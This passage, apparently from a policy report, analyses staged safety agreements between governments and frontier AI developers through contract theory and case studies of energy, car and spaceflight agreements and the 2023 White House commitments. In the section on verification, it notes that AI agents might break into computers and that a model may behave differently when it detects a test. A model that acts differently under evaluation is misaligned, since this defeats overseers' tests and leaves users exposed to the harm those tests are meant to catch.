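A weight above 3.6 would be unusual for a water company, but it is easy to imagine for a frontier developer. If the sums at stake double every year and the periods begin two years apart, period 2 weighs four times as much as period 1, before any discounting. A developer in that position would give up a lot in period 1 to keep the state from learning how cheaply the developer can comply.

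The example also assumes that costs persist. If a new generation of models needs entirely different safeguards, a developer that reveals what the old ones cost discloses little about what the new ones will cost. But the ratchet can work without a perfect correlation between periods. Laffont and Tirole showed that getting firms to reveal their costs fully is still not worthwhile for the state when costs are almost the same from one period to the next. A firm with a strong safety team this year will probably have one next year, so its costs in the two years are likely to be related.

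Firms may also want to impress others besides the state. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether it favoured the firms or the workers. A worker whom other employers would hire has less reason to hide high ability, because the current employer cannot easily exploit it. Developers likewise want customers and investors to know how capable their models are, so they should hide little from a state that sets capability targets. Customers rarely learn what a safeguard cost, so developers have less reason to reveal the cost of safety.

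The problem remains even if the developer is as uncertain as the state. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar finds that when effort is hidden and the parties are still learning, no level of effort between the lowest and the highest can be sustained. If a developer puts little work into a new safeguard, officials may conclude that the safeguard is difficult and set an easier target.

The survey of Tirole's work for the Nobel Prize (2014) concludes from these models that a regulator that cannot resist using what it learns should avoid learning too much, and that it should know less the more the future matters. One way to do this is to review a firm's terms only rarely. Applying this advice to everything would be dangerous for AI safety, because officials need to know what models can do, but it makes more sense for the costs of compliance. A government could let its testers study a model's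 dangers closely while keeping the firm's cost data from the officials who set targets, though a developer may doubt that the two offices will stay separate.

### Four ways to loosen the ratchet

A state that can commit in advance does best to offer the same one-period menu in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. In the example, this is worth 3 more than paying for honesty when the periods count equally, and 12 more than the next best policy in the table when period 2 counts five times as much as period 1.

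However, both sides may later want to change the contract. Suppose a costly firm has taken the small deal and owes 4 more units for 16 in period 2. If the parties replace this with 6 units for 37, the state's surplus rises from 32 to 35 and the firm gains 1. A cheap firm that expects this change can pose as costly and gain 19 in period 2, compared with 8 under the original contract. As the Nobel Prize survey explains, to prevent this the state would have to promise never to renegotiate, even when the firm agrees.

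The Soviet Union tried a version of this remedy. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes a reform, begun in 1971, that let factories choose their own targets. Suppose planners propose a target of 100 units to a factory that can make 110. The factory's bonus rises by 10 roubles for each unit it adds to the target beforehand and by 7 for each unit it makes above the target it chose. The bonus falls by 13 for each unit it is short. Choosing 110 earns an extra 100 roubles, while choosing 100 or 120 earns only 70, so the factory does best by setting its target at what it can make.

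Planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years. Weitzman thought this would make the ratchet much weaker but not remove it. But the instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and officials had tinkered with earlier schemes. In the late 1980s reformers again lengthened the plan period to five years. Linz reports that the ratchet survived, because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets.

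A fixed path of targets for AI would also become outdated quickly. A target for resisting today's attacks could be trivial to meet in two years, or irrelevant if attackers have changed their methods. The state would then have to either enforce a useless target or break its promise not to change the path.

The state can base a firm's target on what its rivals achieve. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985), the price a regulated firm receives depends on the costs of other, identical firms. A firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, so each firm puts the efficient amount of effort into cutting costs.

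Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) proved in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* that a yardstick can remove the harm from the ratchet even if the state cannot bind itself, provided that firms' costs are correlated. Suppose two developers have the same cost type 80 per cent of the time, and the state offers each of them the full-information deals, 12 units for 72 or 6 for 36, in both periods. If the periods count equally, a cheap firm would gain 18 in each, or 36 in total, by posing as costly. The state therefore adds a test in period 1. A firm that claims to be costly receives a bonus of 12 if its rival makes the same claim, and pays a penalty of 48 if its rival claims to be cheap.

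An honest high-cost firm breaks even on this test on average, because 0.8 × 12 equals 0.2 × 48. A low-cost firm that lies while its rival is honest expects to lose 0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 12 = 36, which cancels its gain from lying. The state gets 54 per developer in each period, the same as if it had known their costs from the start.

The penalties grow with the stakes. If period 2 weighs five times as much, the penalty must be 144, and an honest high-cost firm has a one-in-five chance of paying that for work that earned the firm 36. A small developer might go bankrupt, and a court or legislature might refuse to impose such a sum. Weaker correlation also requires larger penalties.

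Rivals can also defeat a yardstick by colluding to perform badly. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, found that collusion between two identical firms is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) presents a model in which adding similar firms can make collusion easier, and a laboratory experiment suggested an even stronger effect. Differences in firm size made collusion harder. There are only a few frontier developers, and they already meet to discuss safety standards. Even without collusion, comparing developers with each other would not reveal a danger that all of them neglect.

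A target can follow an index of the best available safeguards instead of the firm's own record. South Korea's contest for national AI models uses a similar moving target, though for capability. If the index is the average safety score of five developers, one of them that raises its score by 10 points raises its own target by only 2, compared with 10 if the state looked at that firm alone. If the index is the best score in the industry, the leader faces the full ratchet, and its safeguards matter most to the other firms. Somebody also has to compile the index, probably from results that the developers supply.

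Under a capability trigger, a dangerous ability activates an obligation, so a firm that complies cheaply this year does not bring a harder target on itself next year. The firm then has an incentive to hide its model's abilities during testing, rather than how little its safeguards cost. Competition for customers limits such hiding when the dangerous ability is also a selling point. A developer that advertises its model's skill at finding software flaws cannot easily persuade officials that the model lacks that skill. It can more easily hide an ability that no ordinary customer would pay for.

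### When the firm cannot trust the state

Because the state cannot bind itself, it faces a second problem, which would remain even if it knew every firm's costs. Suppose a high-cost developer can spend 30 on research that would make it a low-cost developer in the next period. It would then deliver 12 units at a cost of 72, and the state's surplus would rise by 36, from 36 to 72, which is more than the research costs. But once the developer has spent the 30, the state can offer just 72, which covers the cost of the units but not the research. The developer expects this loss, so it does not do the research.

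If the state could promise beforehand to pay 105 for the 12 units, both would benefit. The developer would cover its costs of 102 and keep 3, and the state's surplus would rise from 36 to 39. Economists call this missed opportunity a hold-up problem. The Nobel Prize survey notes that it is most serious where long-run investment is essential, as in electricity and telecommunications. Research on safeguards fits this description, particularly if a safeguard has no commercial use outside the agreement.

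A yardstick can make hold-up worse. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche point to earlier models in which firms invest to cut their costs, but a regulator that cannot commit in advance uses the yardstick to take all the resulting profit, so the firms have less reason to invest. A scheme that gets honest reports about today's safeguards could therefore discourage developers from looking for better ones.

Changes of government add to the risk, since an administration cannot fully bind the next one. The same administration may also change its mind, as AI developers saw when the Pentagon sought to rewrite terms it had already accepted. A state can partly protect investors by paying some of the research cost in advance, or by agreeing to compensate them if it changes the terms. Either measure makes it more expensive for the state to correct a bad agreement.

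### Who decides when the contract is silent

With a new technology, the parties often cannot describe what they want, although the discussion so far has assumed that they can. Laffont and Tirole mention tasks and technologies that are "costly or impossible to describe in advance" as one reason why long-term commitment fails. In the 1980s and 1990s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of such incomplete contracts. Its central idea is that when a contract does not cover a situation, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide, which economists call a residual control right.

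Suppose an agreement requires outside tests before a developer releases a model, and the developer then builds a powerful model that it uses only for research inside the company. The agreement has no term on whether the tests apply to that model. If the developer has the right to decide, the state must offer something in exchange for testing, whereas if the state has that right, the developer must offer something to avoid a delay.

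The prospect of this bargaining affects what each side does years earlier. Say the developer could spend 10 on a monitoring tool that will be worth 16 in some situation the contract does not mention. If it needs the state's consent to use the tool and expects to split the value equally, it will not build the tool, because its share of 8 is less than the 10 it would spend. If it controls the decision, it gets the full 16 and builds the tool. Likewise, a state has less reason to spend 10 on a testing laboratory if the developer can refuse access and demand half the benefit.

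Under Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, control should go to the side whose investment matters more. In AI safety, an accident may mostly harm people on neither side, and a developer bargaining for its own profit may ignore them. This strengthens the case for letting the state stop a deployment in an emergency. It is a weaker argument for letting the state rewrite a developer's research programme, where hold-up could do more damage. In a staged agreement, a clause on who interprets the next target may matter more than the target itself.

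### Agreements that rest on future dealings

Firms and governments often keep promises that no court would enforce, because they want to deal with each other again. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts. If each side would notice a broken promise and end the relationship, a party keeps its word when

gain from breaking the promise ≤ v × d / (1 − d)

Here v is what the relationship is worth to that party each year, and d is what a dollar next year is worth today, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends anyway. Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping a promised test, and gains $5 million a year from working with the state. If d is 0.9, the future relationship is worth $45 million, so the developer runs the test. If d is 0.75, it is worth only $15 million, so the developer skips the test.

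The state also weighs what it would lose by breaking the agreement. Regulators have often kept their promises to utilities because they needed the companies to keep investing. An administration with two years left has less to lose. If the agreement is worth $5 million a year to it, breaking its word would lose it at most $10 million. A known final date can weaken an agreement long before that date. If neither side will have a reason to cooperate in the last period, neither can expect to be rewarded then for cooperating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the start.

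Rapid growth in AI therefore makes the ratchet worse, because a developer gains more by hiding its costs, but it can also strengthen a relational contract, because both sides have more to lose if cooperation ends. This second effect depends on the developer still needing the state. If growth brings it private computing power and customers everywhere, v may fall to almost nothing just as the targets become demanding.

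### Predictions

Evidence of a ratchet is easy to misread. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers and executives, show that tests in earlier research can detect the effect where none exists. A target that rises after a good year does not prove that anyone held back. Evidence from other industries and from AI can, however, bear on these predictions:

- When a firm's next target depends on its own results, it will meet the current target narrowly and seldom beat it by much.
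- Firms will beat targets more often when these depend on rivals or on outside technical progress, unless a few similar firms can coordinate.
- First-period targets will be easy and uniform, even when the firms have very different costs.
- When the state pays generously for early steps, some firms will collect the money and leave before the demanding steps begin.
- Firms will hide the cost of safeguards more than the capability of their products, because customers and investors reward only the second kind of disclosure.
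- After a government has rewritten one agreement, firms will invest less in safeguards that are useful only under such agreements.
- Serious disputes will concern situations that the text did not foresee, and the side with the right to decide will usually get its way.
- Compliance will weaken as a known end date approaches, or when the firm finds another source of money, computing power or customers.

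## The record of staged agreements in energy, cars and spaceflight

Several governments have run staged agreements long enough to test some of these predictions. Researchers have most closely studied a British scheme that grew out of a tax.

### Britain's discount on an energy tax

In April 2001 Britain began charging the Climate Change Levy, a tax on the energy that businesses use. Firms in energy-intensive industries paid only 20 per cent of the levy if they signed a Climate Change Agreement, which required them to meet a target for energy use or carbon emissions every two years until 2010. A firm that missed a target lost the discount for the next two years and could win it back at the following check, according to *The Climate Change Levy and Climate Change Agreements* (Ray, Sheeran and colleagues, 2007), a review for Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. Unlike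 Denmark, Britain did not reclaim the tax that the firm had already avoided.

The levy added about 15 per cent to a typical business's energy bill. A plant that spent £1 million a year on energy would have owed £150,000 a year at the full rate and £30,000 with the discount, so losing the discount for two years after a failed check would have cost it £240,000. Parliament had already passed the tax, so the government only had to withdraw the discount to penalise a plant that failed.

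In practice, a firm could miss its target and still keep the discount. The environment ministry examined individual firms only if their sector as a whole had missed its target. In 2004 about 250 "target units" (a site or group of sites with a shared target) missed their own targets but kept the discount because others in their sector had done better. A unit could also buy carbon allowances to make up a shortfall, and 1,137 of about 4,200 units did so that year. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) reports that these allowances mostly sold for £7 to £15 per tonne of carbon, while the full levy on gas and electricity amounted to about £30 per tonne.

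### Targets that firms had already met

The government expected the agreements to save 2.5 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2010. At the first check, in 2002, the sectors reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes. According to Martin and colleagues, 88 per cent of units passed that check, 98 per cent passed the second and 99 per cent passed the third.

These totals exaggerate the success. Steelmakers accounted for 2.6 million of the 4.5 million tonnes, mostly because they had cut production. The forecast included only savings that the agreements would cause, whereas the reports included every improvement since a baseline year that each sector chose. More than two-thirds of the sectors chose a year before 2000, so they could claim credit for improvements they had made before the scheme existed.

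The targets were also weak, which Ray and colleagues attribute to the limited information officials had when they negotiated them. A consultants' study had estimated that industry could save 4 million tonnes a year if it took every cost-effective measure and had unlimited capital and management time. The agreed targets came to about 60 per cent of that. But the study covered only 13 industries, whose boundaries did not match those of the sectors in the negotiations. For the rest, the ministry depended on the sectors' own figures for their energy use and potential savings, and some were reluctant to share data they considered commercially sensitive.

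Even the baseline forecast was in dispute. The ministry's consultants expected energy efficiency to improve by 4.8 per cent between 2000 and 2010 without the agreements, which made the average target of 11 per cent look demanding. Martin and colleagues cite two higher forecasts, one of 9.5 per cent and one of 11.5 per cent that included the effect of the levy. If the last forecast was right, the average target required no improvement beyond what was already expected without the agreements.

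Officials had a chance to correct this in 2004, when they renegotiated the later targets. They wanted to tighten each one by at least 5 per cent, and by more where a sector had beaten its 2002 target by more, but they got about 3 per cent. Because of the timetable, they had to settle before they had analysed the 2004 results, which showed that ten sectors had already beaten their new targets for 2010. Motor manufacturers, for example, had agreed to use no more than 3,225 kilowatt-hours per vehicle by 2010 and were already using 2,704.

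### Who knew the true costs?

In *The environmental and economic impacts of the UK climate change agreements*, Ekins and Etheridge (2006) agree that the targets were not stringent and that firms mostly met them well before the due date. But in a passage that Ray and colleagues quote, they argue that managers were generally unaware of cheap ways to save energy until the negotiations made them look, rather than hiding them. Managers persuaded the government that there was little to save, "and then went on to prove themselves wrong". Ekins and Etheridge call this an awareness effect, and conclude that the agreements did more for the environment than a flat tax without discounts would have done.

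If they are right, the standard theory is wrong to assume that a firm knows its own costs. The survey by Ray and colleagues gives them some support. Of 33 businesses with agreements, 23 said that the levy and the negotiations had refocused their attention on energy use, but the same number said that the policy no longer had a discernible effect on their decisions.

The overshooting is also hard to reconcile with the ratchet effect, which should have discouraged firms from beating their targets so openly. A clause in the agreements partly explains it. Firms could sell their surplus savings or set them aside for later, and the ministry could not take those savings into account when it tightened the targets. Firms had worried that the ministry would otherwise penalise them for acting early. By the end of 2004 they had set aside 1.5 million tonnes. The clause removed a reason to hold back, but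 it also stopped the ministry from using some of what it had learned.

How much the agreements achieved depends heavily on what would have happened without them. Ray and colleagues report an official estimate that the agreements were responsible for 1.9 million of the 4.5 million tonnes that firms saved in 2006. Forecasters also cut their estimate of the agreements' effect in 2010 from 2.9 million tonnes to 1.9 million. Firms were on track, but energy prices had risen, so the forecasters thought firms would have saved more energy even without the agreements.

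### Comparing plants inside and outside the scheme

Martin and colleagues avoided such forecasts by comparing plants that paid the full levy with plants that had agreements. But plants had chosen whether to join. A plant that expected to use less energy had good reason to sign, because it would meet its target without extra effort, while one that planned to expand might stay out. Joining also involved fixed costs, so it suited large, energy-intensive plants better than small ones. A simple comparison would therefore mix the effect of the levy with the effects of these differences between plants.

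Martin and colleagues got round this by using the eligibility rules. Only plants with certain polluting processes could join, and the list of processes came from pollution law that was older than the levy. A factory that made glass containers was eligible, for example, but one that recycled them was not, although both used a lot of energy. The researchers could therefore compare eligible with ineligible plants, whether or not the eligible ones had joined. They also checked that energy use in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2001.

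After the levy began, electricity use at ineligible plants fell by about 7 per cent relative to eligible ones. That understates the effect of the tax, because many eligible plants never signed an agreement, so eligibility changed a plant's chance of paying the full levy by only about a third. Correcting for this, Martin and colleagues found that paying the full levy cut a plant's electricity use by 22.6 per cent compared with being in an agreement. Without a correction for which plants chose to sign, the difference was only about 3 per cent and could have been due to chance.

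The estimate rests on about 1,100 plants and stops in 2004, and the matching 8.4 per cent fall in carbon dioxide was too imprecise to rule out chance. It compares the agreements with a tax, not with the absence of any policy, so it does not show that they achieved nothing. But it counts against Ekins and Etheridge's claim that the agreements did better than a flat tax. Their claim depends on a simulated baseline, whereas Martin and colleagues observed real plants under both regimes. If the negotiations made managers more aware of energy, this did not make up for the weaker price signal. Martin and colleagues also found no significant effect of the full levy on jobs, revenue or plant closures, which the discount was supposed to protect against.

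The main problem seems to have been that officials didn't know what to ask for, rather than that firms cheated. As a result, officials gave up an effective tax in exchange for targets that mostly cost the firms little. They could check what firms had done and punish those that failed. By April 2007 the ministry's contractor had audited about 9 per cent of the units. It found errors in 10 to 20 per cent of those audits, but very few of the errors changed whether the unit had passed.

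### The Dutch agreements

The Dutch government began signing long-term energy agreements with industry in 1992. Gerrits, of the Dutch energy agency, and Oudshoff, of the economics ministry, report the official result in *Energy Efficiency through Long-Term Agreements*. Industry improved its energy efficiency by 22.3 per cent between 1989 and 2000, against a target of 20 per cent. The chemical industry, which used 35 per cent of industrial energy, improved by 25 per cent and accounted for much of the total. Thirteen of the 24 sectors missed their targets.

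Rietbergen, Farla and Blok (2002), in *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?*, tried to estimate how much of the energy savings in manufacturing would have happened without the agreements. They examined how firms had changed their investments and, separately, compared the measured improvement with a modelled baseline. They credited the agreements with between a quarter and a half of the savings. That range is wide even though the country studied had years of energy data.

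The data were also less reliable than they looked. Each agreement had its own monitoring method, and Farla and Blok, in *Industrial long-term agreements on energy efficiency in the Netherlands*, found the results too opaque to compare sectors objectively. They recommended uniform rules and independent verification. The measures that the Dutch added or adapted from 2013 included mandatory checks by a government agency, according to *Long-Term Agreements on Energy Efficiency (LTA3/MJA3)* in the International Energy Agency's policy database.

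In 1999 the government switched to benchmarking for the heaviest energy users. Firms promised that by 2012 their plants would be among the most efficient 10 per cent in the world, and the government promised not to impose extra national rules on their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions. Industry had proposed the idea. *Benchmarking the energy efficiency of Dutch industry* estimated that it would save less energy than continuing the earlier agreements. Dutch industry was already so close to the best regions that matching them would have cut its energy use by only about 5 per cent. Such a benchmark requires little improvement from firms that are already near the front, as frontier developers are by definition.

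Smaller energy users instead had to adopt every suitable efficiency measure that would pay for itself within five years. Officials did not need to predict how much energy a firm could save, and firms had to do more as new equipment became cheaper. Officials still had to know what each measure cost and saved, and the firms were again the best source for that.

### The carmakers' pledge

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) recorded the terms, which included an intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 and joint monitoring. The Commission said it intended to propose a law if the carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little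 progress towards it, unless it was satisfied that the cause was outside their control.

The intermediate target turned out to be nearly worthless as a warning. New cars in the EU had averaged 186 grams in 1995, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. A straight line from there to 140 grams in 2008 passes through about 158 grams in 2003, well below the agreed range. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the yearly averages for ACEA's members:

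| Year | Average for new cars (grams of CO2 per km) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 165–170 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | |
| 2007 | 157.0 | |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | |

The carmakers reached the target range for 2003 three years early and had beaten it by 2003, but they still had to cut another 22.5 grams in five years, or 4.5 grams a year. Over the next three years they cut less than 1 gram a year, and in 2008 they missed the final target by 12.3 grams. Because the pledge was collective, no company had broken a promise of its own.

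Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by a campaign group, says the failure was already quite clear by 2006 and inspired the binding law. The Commission announced plans for the law in February 2007, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for new cars and gave each manufacturer its own target, though manufacturers could form pools to meet their targets together. Manufacturers that exceeded their targets had to pay a premium based on the size of the excess.

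The Commission carried out its threat, but slowly. The law applied to part of each manufacturer's fleet from 2012 and to all of it only from 2015, seven years after the deadline the carmakers had missed. In the models of legislative threats, a law that arrives so late gives a firm little reason to keep an expensive promise. The first stage also remained easy to meet after the pledge became law. It covered 65 per cent of new cars, and the European Commission found that 65 per cent of the cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams.

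Emissions did fall faster once the law was on its way, by 11.9 grams between 2007 and 2009, but it is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Transport & Environment report that carmakers brought out fuel-saving models in 2008 in response to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. The recession then pushed buyers towards smaller cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers had promised to reach 140 grams by 2009 and got to 142.6 and 141.8 that year, so carmakers could come close to meeting a voluntary target.

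### NASA's milestone payments

NASA needed a new way to carry cargo to the International Space Station because the Space Shuttle was due to retire. In 2006 it began using staged agreements to help private companies develop spacecraft for the job. The agreements listed milestones such as design reviews, engine tests and demonstration flights, with a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only when a company completed a milestone, and the company covered any cost overrun. Companies also had to invest their own money, and some milestones required them to show that they had raised it.

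In August 2006 NASA signed agreements worth up to $278 million with SpaceX and up to $207 million with Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended its agreement in October 2007. By then NASA had paid the company about $32 million, or 15 per cent of the maximum under its agreement. Four months later NASA signed a new agreement worth $170 million with Orbital Sciences.

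The financing milestone also gave NASA information that did not come from Rocketplane Kistler, because private investors had to judge whether the company could succeed, and they refused to fund it. An AI safety agreement can't easily use the same method, because investors judge whether a developer will make money, and a developer may do that with poor safeguards.

SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013, both more than two years behind their original schedules. NASA had meanwhile added $118 million to each agreement for extra milestones, mostly tests to reduce the risk of failure, so fixed milestone payments did not keep the total price fixed. The companies also had a reason to finish because NASA had given them contracts in December 2008 to supply the station, worth $1.6 billion to SpaceX and $1.9 billion to Orbital.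 They could not earn most of that money without a working spacecraft.

### Why a docking is easier to verify than a safe model

When Dragon arrived, astronauts caught it with the station's robotic arm and attached it to the station. NASA tracked the approach itself and the station's crew unloaded the cargo, so NASA did not have to rely on the company's account. The test was also the task NASA wanted done, so any company that passed it had provided something useful.

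A safety target for an AI model usually requires that something *not* happen, in more situations than anyone can test. Suppose that outside testers put a developer's agents in 1,000 situations that tempt them to break into another computer, and see no break-ins. An agent that breaks in 3 times in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If customers' agents meet a million such situations a month, that rate means 3,000 break-ins a month. The calculation also makes the test results look better than they should, because it assumes that the 1,000 situations resemble those outside the test. Attackers look for situations that the testers missed, and a model, unlike a spacecraft, may behave differently when it detects a test.

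Some AI targets, like a spacecraft docking, can be verified. Testers can check whether a model solves a given problem or whether a developer has installed an automatic cut-off. A government can pay for such steps much as NASA did, though completing them does not prove that the model is safe.

### Four points of comparison

| Agreement | Measurable target | Outside data | Credible fallback | Number of firms |
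|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy agreements | Yes, mostly energy use per unit of output | Good on results, poor on what firms could achieve | Strong: a tax already in force | About 4,500 target units in 2006 |
| Dutch energy agreements | Yes, but methods differed between sectors | Limited, with little independent checking | Moderate: exclusion from the agreement and ordinary regulation | About 1,250 company units |
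| European carmakers' pledge | Yes, emissions in a standard test | Good: official data on new cars | Slow: a law that the Commission had yet to propose | One association of carmakers |
| NASA cargo programme | Yes, a completed test or flight | Very good: NASA's own engineers and the station's crew | Strong: stop paying and sign another company | Two at a time |
| Frontier AI in the United States | For actions and some abilities, but not for overall safety | Poor | Weak: no federal licence or pending law | Six signatories of the Accord |

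All four older agreements had a measurable target, so measurement alone does not explain why some worked better than others. Britain had a strong fallback but did not know what firms could achieve, and firms complied with weak targets. The European Commission could see the carmakers falling behind each year but had no penalty ready. NASA had both the knowledge and the means to act, and its programme came closest to delivering what the state had asked for. Four cases are too few to show that these two conditions made the difference, and NASA's programme may also have done better because NASA was a customer and its suppliers wanted to build spacecraft anyway.

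Frontier AI compares best in its small number of firms. Britain checked sectors before firms partly because it had thousands of sites to deal with, and sector averages hid many failures. A government that deals with six developers can set a target for each one and examine each one every time. Having few firms also has drawbacks. Rivals that make a joint promise may run into competition law. CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reports that the carmakers' pledge could not start until the Commission had cleared it. More seriously, NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler because it did not yet depend on the company, but a government whose agencies already use a developer's models does not have that freedom.

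The United States' current fallback if an agreement fails is closer to the European Commission's in 1998 than to Britain's in 2001, and the Commission had at least said it would legislate. A legislature could in principle adapt the British design by imposing a charge or a strict testing duty on all frontier developers and relaxing it for those that meet agreed targets. The consequence of failure would then already be law. The British record suggests that the government should not grant this relief too easily.

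The use of outside data would be harder to copy in AI agreements. Officials in all these industries could draw on decades of experience with engines, furnaces or rockets, yet the British and Dutch still could not agree on what would have happened without their agreements. AI safeguards have little history to extrapolate from. AI development is also faster. Britain renegotiated its targets in 2004 using results from 2002, and the delay made ten of them obsolete. An AI developer may release several models in that time.

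These earlier agreements differ most clearly from AI agreements in the harm done by a missed target. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so Britain lost little by letting one firm's surplus make up for another's shortfall. Europe got most of the benefit of the carmakers' pledge even though they missed it. But if five AI developers keep their agents under control and a sixth does not, the extra care taken by the five does not protect the people whose computers the sixth developer's agents break into.

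## Voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies first made written safety promises to the White House three years before the Accord. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a three-page list of eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Five of the Accord's six signatories had also signed this earlier list. The list had no stages or deadlines, but researchers have since compared it with what the companies published, which nobody can yet do for the Accord.

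### The promises of 2023

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (anyone who copies them has the model), and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

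The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In the September version, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, so that the company's next big release would be covered.

The White House presented the commitments as a first step while it prepared rules. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Firms in Segerson and Miceli's model similarly sign because they expect a law if they refuse. The threat of regulation faded when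 President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed formally in place.

### Scoring 16 companies

The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked this using what each company had published up to the end of 2024. They split the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays bounties to people who find flaws in its systems, and gave a company a point for each indicator its publications showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those cases.

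The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had published nothing that earned a point. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. A company might have good reasons not to publish details of its security, but a bounty can attract reports only if people know about it.

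The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, which they did through testing agreements with a federal institute. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had the resources or authority to act. This fits the prediction that developers will advertise abilities more readily than safeguards, though describing a model's abilities is one of the easiest promises to keep.

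The seven companies that signed first had an average score of 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies volunteered, as with the British energy agreements.

### What public documents cannot show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security scores the same as a company with none. The scores can also be too generous. A company earns a point for describing a safeguard, whether or not staff still use it when a release is running late. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta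 got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The average of 53 per cent therefore does not measure the share of promises that the companies kept, and it does not account for the importance of each promise. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company that left its weights unprotected could still score 90 per cent.

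The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, stating what they did about each one and whether they acted differently because of it. They also recommend wording commitments more precisely and tailoring them to each company's place in the industry.

The lack of a monitor is a bigger problem for leverage than any of the low scores. If nobody outside a company can tell whether it protects its model weights, there is almost no chance of detecting a failure to do so, and therefore almost no leverage, however severe the consequence.

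### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed another voluntary commitment. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. The companies promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

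The promise to hold a model back resembles a capability trigger, and keeping it could cost a company far more than anything on the 2023 list. It is also much harder to audit. A researcher can count the published outlines in an afternoon, but the promise to hold back takes effect only when a company measures its own model's risks and finds them too high. If no company ever holds a model back, an outsider who has read only the outlines cannot tell whether the models were safe or the measurements were lenient.

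### The four layers of the Accord

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to have:

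1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team: company staff check that the controls are working and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator: an independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
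4. A board committee: independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

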